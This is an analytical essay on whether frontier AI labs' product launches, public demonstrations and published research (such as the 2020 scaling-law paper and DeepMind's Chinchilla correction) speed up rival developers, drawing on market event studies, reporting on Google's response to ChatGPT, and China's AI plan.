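### Why a quick response can only be scheduling

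Even if such a study found that labs release sooner after a rival's launch, a response within days or weeks could only be a change in the release schedule. Training a frontier model takes months, so a model released two weeks after a rival's launch must already have been nearly ready.

GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, came out a week after Anthropic's release. That release could have affected GPT-5.5's launch date but not OpenAI's decision to develop it.

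A change of schedule can still mean less safety testing. Axios reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and Codex but held back access for outside developers until it had finished adding cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI may have been in a hurry to launch, or this may have been an ordinary staged release. Either way, it delayed those developers' access rather than release the model to them without the safeguards.

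The speed-up in a rival's capabilities would appear much later, in models it started or redesigned because of the launch. At the pace of early 2026, about 21 other flagship releases would come out in the six months after any one launch, so it would be hard to tell from release dates alone which release had led the rival to change its plans.

### How an event study works

Market prices react much faster than research programmes. An event study compares the return on a share around an event with the return it would normally have had:

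abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period. β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

Here is an invented example for Alphabet, Google's parent company, with α = 0 and β = 1.1. On the day of an Anthropic release, the market rises by 0.5% and Alphabet falls by 0.9%. Alphabet should have risen by 0.55%, so its abnormal return is −1.45%. The next day the market falls by 1.0% and Alphabet falls by 1.3%, which is 0.2 points more than the expected 1.1%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −1.65%.

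A two-day fall of 1.65% is not enough to blame Anthropic. If Alphabet's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5% a day, it varies by about 2.1% over two days, so a fall of this size is ordinary noise. Averaged over 20 releases, the noise shrinks to about 0.5%, and an average fall of 1.65% would be clearly larger than the noise. Anthropic has made roughly 20 flagship releases since 2023, so this study is possible for Alphabet.

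A test based on Alphabet's share price would have to account for the fact that Alphabet owns part of Anthropic as well as competing with it. A successful Claude model could lower the expected profits from Google's Gemini and raise the value of Alphabet's stake in Anthropic, and the share price would reflect both effects.

Even a clear fall in Alphabet's share price would not tell us whether Google was about to speed up. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, and investors might sell because they expect an expensive race or because they expect Google to fall behind without speeding up. An event study can measure those expectations, but not how many researchers or chips a rival then puts into its next model.

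### What happens to share prices

Borri and colleagues tested whether 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI raised the share prices of firms whose shares usually rise when people use more AI. They did not look at how the five developers' own shares moved.

To find these firms, they built a weekly index from the growth in OpenRouter's traffic, spending and number of users. They then estimated how each US share price moved with the index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the market as a whole. They put the fifth of firms with the strongest positive link in a high-exposure group and the fifth at the other end in a low-exposure group.

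From the release day through the fifth trading day after it, the high-exposure group did better by 1.7%. Adjusting for other traits that predict returns, such as firm size, profitability and recent share-price gains, reduced the difference to 0.9%. The unadjusted result is statistically strong, but the adjusted one is significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual standard. The response to 36 releases by other developers was smaller.

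The high-exposure group also did better in weeks without a frontier release, by about 0.34% a week. About 0.4 points of the 1.7% would therefore have been normal for a window of that length, which makes the effect of a release look smaller.

The group had also begun to pull ahead before the releases. Measured from five days before, its advantage reached about 3.5%, and about half of that came before release day. News may have leaked, or companies may tend to release models when AI shares are already rising. Releases are also so close together that the days before one often overlap with the days after another.

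The high-exposure firms are mostly not rivals of the AI labs. The S&P 500 company with the highest exposure is AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, and the travel company Expedia also ranks high. The chipmaker AMD is among the lowest. The result suggests that investors raise their expectations of firms that gain from wider AI use, but it provides very little evidence about what OpenAI and Google expect each other to do.

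An earlier study, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), looked at the effect of ChatGPT alone. As Borri and colleagues summarise it, the study scored firms by how many of their workers' tasks generative AI could affect, and found that high-scoring firms gained about 5% relative to low-scoring ones after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT. Focusing on one product avoids mixing OpenAI's releases with those of other developers, but this study too measures the expected value of AI to the firms that use it. A rival developer might have taken the rise as a sign of a large market and invested more, though the study can't show that any did.

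### Why bond yields moved in opposite directions

Bond prices can reflect expectations about the whole economy. If people expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, they have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher interest rates. A release that made either outcome seem more likely should push up long-term bond yields.

*Do markets believe in transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found the opposite. Long-term US yields fell around major releases, according to the account of the study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). The releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered yields by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average of about 4.25%. That is a surprisingly large effect for product launches, especially as forecasters were moving their AGI dates earlier at around the same time.

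Almost all the models in that study were closed, meaning the developer did not release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Björkegren added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. His sample had 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 24 closed and 23 open.

In the simplest comparison, he measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open release. For all 47 releases together, the change was close to zero.

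These long windows overlap heavily. Forty-seven windows of 31 trading days add up to 1,457 days, but there were only about 700 trading days in the period. An average day was therefore in two windows at once. Björkegren dealt with this by estimating the contribution of each day before and after a release in a single regression:

Δy(t) = μ + Σᵢ Σₛ αₛ × D(i, s, t) + ε(t)

Δy(t) is the change in the yield on day t, and μ is its ordinary daily trend. D equals 1 if day t comes s days after release i, where s is negative for days before the release. αₛ is the average effect s days after a release. If 10 March is three days after one launch and four days before another, that day's change in the model is the sum of α₃, α₋₄, the trend and random noise ε(t). Adding up the α values gives the total movement.

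The regression produced the same pattern with slightly larger changes. Björkegren's most precise findings were the difference between open and closed releases and the fall around closed ones. In some of his checks, the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the trend.

The closed releases come largely from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so this market result is the most relevant to safety-focused labs. It gives little support to the idea that investors expect such releases to set off an investment race. If investors had expected rivals to borrow heavily for new data centres, that alone should have pushed yields up. But yields depend on so many other things that a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

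There is also reason to doubt that news about AI capabilities caused the movements in yields. Yields didn't react noticeably more to better models, or to models closer to the frontier. The method assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that affects bonds, and Björkegren accepts that open and closed releases might have coincided with different market conditions.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

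The releases of DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 show how investors react when a strong competitor appears, although neither company is a safety-focused lab. Both models were close to the frontier when they were released. Taboga (2026) compared them in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. The table gives price changes from that comparison, not adjusted for overall market movements.

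| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The main US share index fell by the same amount in both periods, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs and charged far less than its closest competitor. Investors took this to mean that AI companies would need fewer chips, and they sold Nvidia shares. Kimi K3 was priced more like other frontier models, so investors had less reason to revise their forecasts of chip demand. This time the biggest losers were two other Chinese developers that, like Moonshot, depended mainly on selling models.

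Taboga warns against reading these figures as the effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also reassessing semiconductor shares, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but Taboga's window starts on 24 January because prices mostly moved after that date. Choosing a window after seeing when prices moved tends to make the reaction look larger. Borri and colleagues, who include R1 among their 29 releases, count from the original release date.

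The futures offer a rare market price for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet listed their shares. In principle, a researcher could use them to see how investors value OpenAI after each Anthropic launch. But these contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where low trading volumes may make prices unreliable. The study also couldn't separate the effects of the two companies' releases when both came on the same day.

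A rival that falls in value may slow down, because raising money becomes more expensive. After losing 35% of its value, Zhipu would have to sell about 54% more shares to raise the same sum.

Taboga writes that US companies responded to Kimi K3 with rapid product releases. But those companies were already releasing models so often that several launches would probably have followed in the next few weeks anyway.

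The aftermath of DeepSeek R1 is more informative because investors had in effect forecast what the rest of the industry would do. The fall in Nvidia's share price in January 2025 implied that AI companies would buy fewer chips than investors had previously expected. Over the next eighteen months, demand for AI chips did not decline, and use of both open and closed models grew. US labs also released open-weight models of their own, which Taboga regards as partly a response to the new competition. Anyone using January's share prices to predict how much computing power rivals would put into AI would have wrongly expected a slowdown.

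## Demonstrations that change what rivals believe is possible

Even if it has lost no customers, a company may speed up because it sees another company succeed at something it had thought too risky to fund, and decides to try it too. A product launch can have this effect while also taking customers, which makes the two effects hard to separate. But a demonstration does not require a product. Companies and governments took notice of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, although DeepMind never sold it.

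### How one firm's success changes another's decision

A hypothetical project costs $1 billion and brings in $4 billion if it succeeds. A firm that cares only about expected profit will fund it if the chance of success is above 25%.

The firm has doubts about the method. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the method is sound, in which case a capable firm would succeed 60% of the time. If the method is unsound, a firm would succeed only 5% of the time, by luck. The chance of success is therefore

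0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5%

and the firm turns the project down.

Then a competitor tries the method and succeeds. This raises the chance that the method is sound to (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ 0.215, or about 84%, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. The firm's own chance of success is now 0.84 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.05, or about 51%, so it funds the project. The project would still be worth funding, though barely, if sharing the market with the competitor halved the income to $2 billion.

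Demonstrations like the competitor's success mostly sway firms that were already close to investing. A firm that already put its chance of success above 25% would be spending the money anyway. A firm that gave the method only a 1% chance of being sound would revise its chance of success to about 11% and still decline to invest.

A public failure can slow rivals down. If the competitor had failed, the firm's estimate would have dropped from 21.5% to about 13%. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in less than a day, after internet trolls prompted it to make racist statements. Large technology companies had been nervous about such releases ever since, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post report republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

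### GPT-3 convinced researchers more than executives

OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. The journalist Karen Hao describes the reaction at other companies in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). At Google, Jeff Dean, then head of research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) also asked for more resources, but their managers were not interested, so the researchers put together what compute they could find. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu treated large language models as one more research topic and kept their other projects going.

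DeepMind was the exception, because it put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, also influenced that decision with a memo arguing for larger language models, which he circulated months before GPT-3 came out.

Several companies had trained models at least as large as GPT-3 before ChatGPT came out, though Hao's account could give the impression that very little happened in that period. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, or weights. Huawei announced a model with up to 200 billion in April 2021, and DeepMind described one with 280 billion that December. Google followed with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM in April 2022, and Meta released a model the size of GPT-3 a month later. Google's executives may have rejected Dean's plan to combine everything in one project, but the company was still funding very large models.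 Before ChatGPT, however, executives had not reorganised their companies around these models.

One possible reason is that GPT-3 showed the method worked but not that it would make money. Suppose the invented firm needs both, and at first puts the chance that the method works at 40% and the chance that customers will pay at 25%. Multiplying them gives a 10% chance of success. GPT-3 raises the first number to 90%, which brings the chance of success to 22.5%, still below the 25% the firm requires. ChatGPT then raises the second number to 70%, which brings it to 63%. The firm commits its money only after ChatGPT, but it would be a mistake to credit ChatGPT with the whole decision, because GPT-3 had already more than doubled the firm's estimate.

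### Google's code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it in the first five days. Google, Meta and two of China's largest technology companies all took visible steps within five months.

| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google | Declares a "code red" and reassigns staff |
| 6 February 2023 | Google | Announces its chatbot Bard |
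| 24–27 February 2023 | Meta | Releases the LLaMA models to researchers, then announces a generative AI product group |
| 16 March 2023 | Baidu | Presents its chatbot Ernie Bot |
| 21 March 2023 | Google | Opens Bard to the public in the US and UK |
| 11 April 2023 | Alibaba | Presents its chatbot Tongyi Qianwen |
| 20 April 2023 | Google | Announces the merger of its Brain research team with DeepMind |
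| 6 December 2023 | Google | Launches Gemini, the merged group's first major model |

The best evidence about Google comes from an internal memo and audio recording that Grant and Metz described in The New York Times in December 2022. They reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups, and that staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments were to help develop and release AI products until a conference planned for May. Unlike reports of OpenAI's refocus in 2026, their article shows effort being diverted from safety, though it does not say how many people moved or what work they left.

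A second New York Times report, carried by Khaleej Times in January 2023, described a slide presentation with plans for more than 20 new products and a version of Google's search engine with chatbot features. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned for meetings about a possible threat to the company's $149 billion search business. The Decoder, relaying Bloomberg, reported that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users.

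ChatGPT probably caused less new work than the 20 products suggest. A panel of Google executives reviewed several of them less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so the company must have started those earlier. They included a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, which has little to do with frontier models.

The changes to Google's safety review are more worrying. The January report listed three:

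- A fast-track process called the "Green Lane" pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly.
- Teams developing AI would be able to carry out their own reviews.
- Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI.

Google did plan to prioritize accuracy and safety for the search chatbot. For other products it set a lower standard, aiming to limit hateful or dangerous content rather than prevent it. Google's own analysis also found that its tools were worse at identifying such content than OpenAI reported its tools to be. The documents only describe plans, so they can't show how many products Google later approved with less testing.

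Bard's first demonstration, in February, contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. At a staff meeting in March, an employee called the demo "demoralizing", according to Fortune (2023).

### Fear of losing customers or a change of belief

Google had a commercial reason to react because search advertising was its main business and Microsoft was adding similar technology to its competing search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in 2023 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance" (Fortune, 2025). Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, thought Google might now see a threat to its core business and decide to take a risk.

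But Google also seems to have changed its mind about what the public would accept. Pichai later said ChatGPT had excited him because "the window had shifted", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Before November 2022, a company could reasonably expect its reputation to suffer if its chatbot made things up. ChatGPT became very popular even though it constantly made factual errors.

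Meta is a clearer example because it had no search engine to defend. It released its own chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe", and blamed Meta for being too careful about what the chatbot could discuss. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that after ChatGPT's success, Meta employees wrote internal memos urging the company to approve AI projects faster. Meta had lost few if any chatbot users to OpenAI, but it had learned that people wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions, which is a bad thing for a safety-focused lab to teach its rivals.

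In China, Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced in February 2023 that he would put $50 million into a start-up to build a Chinese OpenAI. He had no AI business that could lose customers to ChatGPT, so he probably invested because his beliefs about what was possible had changed.

### How soon someone else would have done it

How much ChatGPT could have sped up rivals depends on how soon someone else would have given an equally convincing demonstration. At least two other companies already had chatbots that might have provided one. Google announced LaMDA in 2021, warning at the time that people could misuse it (Fortune, 2023), and gave consumers limited access from August 2022. Anthropic had trained Claude by the spring of 2022 but was holding it back.

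Pichai told a conference in October 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". According to NDTV, he added that the chatbot had not yet reached a level that people would have accepted from Google. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, had said that the company planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. Both accounts are open to doubt, because Pichai has an interest in showing that Google was not far behind, and Lemoine was known for claiming that LaMDA was sentient. Google also had a reason to keep delaying, since people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on advertisements.

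If Pichai is right, ChatGPT barely changed when Google released its chatbot. Google opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT came out, which is already "a few months down the line". Bard also ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so its launch is almost no evidence of when Google's capabilities improved. ChatGPT would have had a larger effect on Gemini if Google would otherwise have merged its two AI groups later or given them less compute.

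A chatbot from Google might not have had the same influence on other companies. BlenderBot was open to the public and did not set off an investment boom, and a cautious version of LaMDA could have been just as dull. But several researchers had left Google to start their own companies, and one of these, Character.AI, had opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Someone would probably have released a hit chatbot within about a year.

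Hao argues for a much longer delay. She concludes that before ChatGPT, no other company or investor, even in Silicon Valley, was willing to put that much money into scaling. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology without explaining clearly what it would look like and what it would be good for. On this view, OpenAI was unusual in its wealthy backers, its ideas and Altman's ability to raise money.

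Hao's claim and Pichai's can both be true, because they concern different counterfactuals. Pichai imagines a world where GPT-3 exists but OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT, while Hao imagines one without OpenAI's whole programme. Google's large models of 2021 and 2022 don't refute her, since GPT-3 may have inspired them and Google spent far less on them than companies spent on models later. Meena, a chatbot that Google described in January 2020, before GPT-3, is better evidence against her. It had only 2.6 billion parameters, but Google had found that larger versions held better conversations. Hao also shows only that nobody else had made the big investment by November 2022, so somebody might still have made it in 2024.

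The two answers imply very different limits: releasing ChatGPT when it did probably let OpenAI speed up its rivals by months at most, while founding OpenAI could have sped them up by years. Suppose that without ChatGPT a similar hit would have appeared six months later, and Google would have reacted in the same way. Google would then have announced the merger in October 2023 instead of April, and launched Gemini by June 2024 at the latest. Six months is the maximum because Google was already training large models and might have reached Gemini's abilities sooner by another route. If, without OpenAI, nobody would have shown that scaling works until three years later, the maximum is three years.

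### AlphaGo and China's plan for AI

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion.

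There is some direct evidence of a connection. When the plan came out, two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat had had a profound effect on the country's politicians. The investor Kai-Fu Lee made the same argument in *AI Superpowers* (2018), comparing the matches to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The professors' account is stronger evidence because they had dealt with the officials.

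However, the Chinese government was interested in AI before either match. In July 2015 it made AI a priority in "Internet Plus", its strategy for using the internet across the economy. Baidu had hired the American AI researcher Andrew Ng to lead its research the year before. The White House also published reports on AI and its economic effects in late 2016, which gave Beijing another reason to write a national strategy. The plan came too soon after Ke Jie's defeat for that match to have prompted it. AlphaGo's victory in Seoul probably made AI more urgent for Chinese leaders and may have brought the plan forward, but China would very likely have written one anyway.

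Three years after the government published its plan, China's largest technology companies still saw GPT-3 as a side project, according to Hao. Even if AlphaGo sped up Chinese AI in general, it had done little to speed up work on large language models there by 2020.

### Anthropic's claims about AI that builds AI

A more recent demonstration concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. In June, *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were on average shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Favaro and Clark said full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. A week later, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap.

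Similar programmes followed over the summer. In August Jeff Dean and three other leading Google researchers announced Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims first to automate machine-learning research, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind's top researchers* (2026). On 13 September Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round, up to $3 billion, on its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That month OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

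The order of events suggests that Anthropic influenced these companies, but most of them had started earlier:

- OpenAI set its goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028 in October 2025, eight months before Anthropic's article.
- Google DeepMind had AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that discovers algorithms, by May 2025, when Romero (2025), in *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself*, described it as the beginning of recursive AI.
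- Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models was built by the one before and that people were becoming less involved, according to Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

Anthropic's products may have been more persuasive than its article. Google had formed its coding team in April, before the article appeared. Android Authority reported that Brin wrote in a memo that Google must "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", meaning the ability of models to carry out long tasks. Google's engineers could try Claude Code themselves instead of taking Anthropic's word for its abilities.

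By November, Kavukcuoglu, the new head of DeepMind, was crediting self-improvement for faster progress on Gemini, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). This is Google's own account of its progress. AlphaEvolve shows that Google had already been working on self-improvement for at least 18 months, though Anthropic may have made it a higher priority there.

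On 17 September, Anthropic published more figures, saying that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from none in February. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction, under human supervision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026), Anthropic wanted to narrow the gap between what AI companies and the public know, and it urged other developers to publish similar figures. Governments need this kind of information to decide whether to slow AI down, but a rival can also conclude from it that automating research is worth paying for.

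OpenAI and Google probably learned little from the announcement, because they can measure how much work their own models do. Developers further behind have less experience, so they have more to learn from Anthropic's figures. But even if the figures persuade these developers to automate their research, they may not have enough chips to do it quickly. In the South China Morning Post article that CNA republished, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that Chinese companies still appeared several months behind American ones and that a shortage of compute was holding them back.

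## Published research that rivals can build on

A demonstration shows rivals that something is possible. A research paper may also show them how to do it, what result to expect for a given amount of money, and which experiments don't work.

Learning which changes don't help can save a lab a lot of time. Suppose a lab wants to test twelve changes to its training method, and each test occupies its chips for two weeks. If a competitor has published evidence that nine of the changes make no difference, the lab can finish in six weeks instead of 24. The paper saves the lab at most 18 weeks, and less if the lab could have run several tests at once or if it repeats some of the nine because it doesn't trust the paper.

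### How a scaling law turns a budget into a forecast

In January 2020, OpenAI published the best-known forecast of this kind, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how their error fell as model size, data and compute increased. Several of the ten authors, including Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

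A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, or loss, is high if it gives a low probability to the token that comes next. A loss of L means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L).

For a developer with plenty of data and the best model size for its budget, Kaplan and colleagues found that

L = (310,000,000 ÷ C)^0.05

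where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One such unit is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. The table applies the formula to three budgets.

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in January 2020, gives a formula that predicts a language model's loss from the compute used to train it. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. This gain is modest, but a developer can estimate it before paying for a training run. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, needed about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute. The formula predicts a loss of 1.76 for that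 amount. Anyone who read the paper when it came out could have made this forecast, although the largest model in the study was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

OpenAI later used the same approach to reduce the risk of a much larger project. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss soon after training began, using only small models trained in the same way. It could also predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used no more than a thousandth of its compute. If a full training run costs $100 million, a test with a thousandth of the compute costs about $100,000.

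The forecast covers a model's loss but not its usefulness. A fall in loss from 2.11 to 1.68 does not show whether the model can write working software or whether anyone will pay for it.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that developers could largely stop worrying about a model's shape. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Shape still mattered, since making up a 3% difference through scale alone would take about 80% more compute. But a rival could choose a sensible shape and spend its time on something else.

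### What to do with ten times the compute

A developer with a larger compute budget can train a bigger model, use more text, or do both. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best amount of data in proportion to C^0.27, where C is the compute used for training. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times as much text.

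Two years later DeepMind reached a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, each in proportion to about C^0.5. Ten times the compute then calls for a model 3.2 times larger and 3.2 times as much text. (Sebastian Borgeaud is the researcher who led Google's coding team in 2026.)

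| Increase in compute | Model size, Kaplan | Data, Kaplan | Model size and data, Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×10 | ×5.4 | ×1.9 | ×3.2 each |
| ×100 | ×29 | ×3.5 | ×10 each |
| ×1,000 | ×155 | ×6.5 | ×32 each |

If a developer that has trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens got ten times the compute, the 2020 rule would have it train a 54-billion-parameter model on about 370 billion tokens. DeepMind's rule would have it train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 630 billion tokens.

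Part of the disagreement comes from the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step. Developers usually reduce it during training. Kaplan and colleagues reduced it on the same schedule in every run and measured performance along the way. A model halfway through a long schedule does worse than a model whose schedule ends at that point, so these measurements underestimated how well short runs could do. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of the run, and also studied larger models.

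Kaplan and colleagues had reported that the choice of schedule made little difference to a fully trained model. To a rival, studying schedules therefore looked like another dead end, but the mistake lay in the schedule. A published list of dead ends can slow readers down if it includes something that matters.

### Which rivals followed the 2020 rule

According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan's 2020 paper led the field to train larger and larger models. Many developers used about 300 billion tokens, following both its rule and the way OpenAI had trained GPT-3. Their account is good evidence about DeepMind in particular, because Jack Rae, lead author of the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, was one of Hoffmann's co-authors.

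The table compares Gopher with two other large models, Google's PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia. The last column shows the size, scaled from GPT-3, that Kaplan's exponent would give for each model's training compute.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Size under Kaplan's rule (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 175 |
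| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 247 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 364 |
| PaLM | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 800 |

Only Gopher is close to the size given by the rule. Megatron-Turing NLG is far larger, and PaLM is a third smaller. These developers seem to have learned from OpenAI that bigger models are better, without applying its exact proportions. The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 may have influenced them as much as the scaling law did, since it gave them a complete example to imitate. Google described PaLM in April 2022, about a week after DeepMind published its correction, which came too late for Google to redesign the model.

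Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute for a model like OpenAI's GPT-3, but didn't appreciate how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with scale. On this account, OpenAI's forecast of the gains from scale sped up DeepMind and Google more than its method did.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the papers themselves. The essay *Scaling hypothesis* notes that the public noticed GPT-3's results only after OpenAI let people try the model, which was within weeks of publishing the paper. Geoffrey Irving wrote his memo to his DeepMind colleagues before GPT-3, so DeepMind might have scaled up without reading either paper.

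### Baidu had published power laws in 2017

Before OpenAI, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported that error falls predictably with scale. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues studied translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. In each field, error fell as a power of the amount of training data. The exponents were usually between −0.07 and −0.35, so doubling the data usually cut error by 5% to 22%.

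Hestness and colleagues at Baidu also found that better model designs lowered the error but did not make it fall any faster as data grew. They therefore presented larger data sets and more computation as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, and suggested using their curves to estimate what further progress would cost. They cited an earlier example from speech recognition, a 2016 paper whose lead author, Dario Amodei, had worked at Baidu before OpenAI.

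Kaplan and colleagues added a formula relating performance to compute and a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. They also used the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, whereas Baidu's translation experiments used an older kind of network. These additions were useful, but Baidu had published part of the forecast two years earlier.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the model size needed to fit a data set grows more slowly than the data, while Kaplan's rule makes the model grow faster than the data. The two teams were answering different questions, since Baidu did not ask how best to spend a fixed amount of compute. Still, a careful reader in 2020 had some reason to doubt that data mattered as little as Kaplan's rule implied.

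Baidu's 2017 paper weakens the case that OpenAI's publication gave rivals something they could not have found elsewhere. But by Hao's account, Baidu did little with the idea, even after GPT-3 came out. Since Baidu left its own forecast unused for more than two years, another developer might not have acted on it soon either. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3 probably influenced rivals more than the formula did.

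### Whether the 2020 rule held rivals back

Rivals that followed Kaplan's rule may have wasted compute on models that were too large. DeepMind tested whether such models were too large by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher, which was four times larger, and did better on a wide range of tests. Its average accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, was 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher's.

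By the six-operations estimate, Megatron-Turing NLG took about 46% more training compute than Chinchilla and still did worse. So Microsoft and Nvidia could apparently have trained a better model with about two-thirds of the compute, although some of Chinchilla's advantage may come from better data or engineering. Megatron-Turing NLG would also cost over seven times as much to run as Chinchilla, because the cost of producing each token is roughly proportional to a model's size.

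The 2020 paper's encouragement to scale probably outweighed the compute it caused companies to waste. Suppose a company would have spent $1 million on a well-proportioned model but, after reading the paper, spends $10 million and wastes a third of it. The company still gets about $6.7 million worth of useful training. OpenAI also followed its own rule with GPT-3, so the mistake did not give it an advantage over its competitors.

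DeepMind's correction may have sped up rivals more directly than the original rule did. Any developer that could afford to train Gopher could now train a better model, without new chips, by making it smaller and using more training data. The new model would also cost a quarter as much to run. Meta's largest LLaMA model, released in February 2023, had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost the same ratio as Chinchilla.

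Someone else would probably have found the mistake before long. Most of the 400 models in DeepMind's study were small, and several companies were spending enough on large models to make the question worth checking. The study is therefore more likely to have sped rivals up by months than by years.

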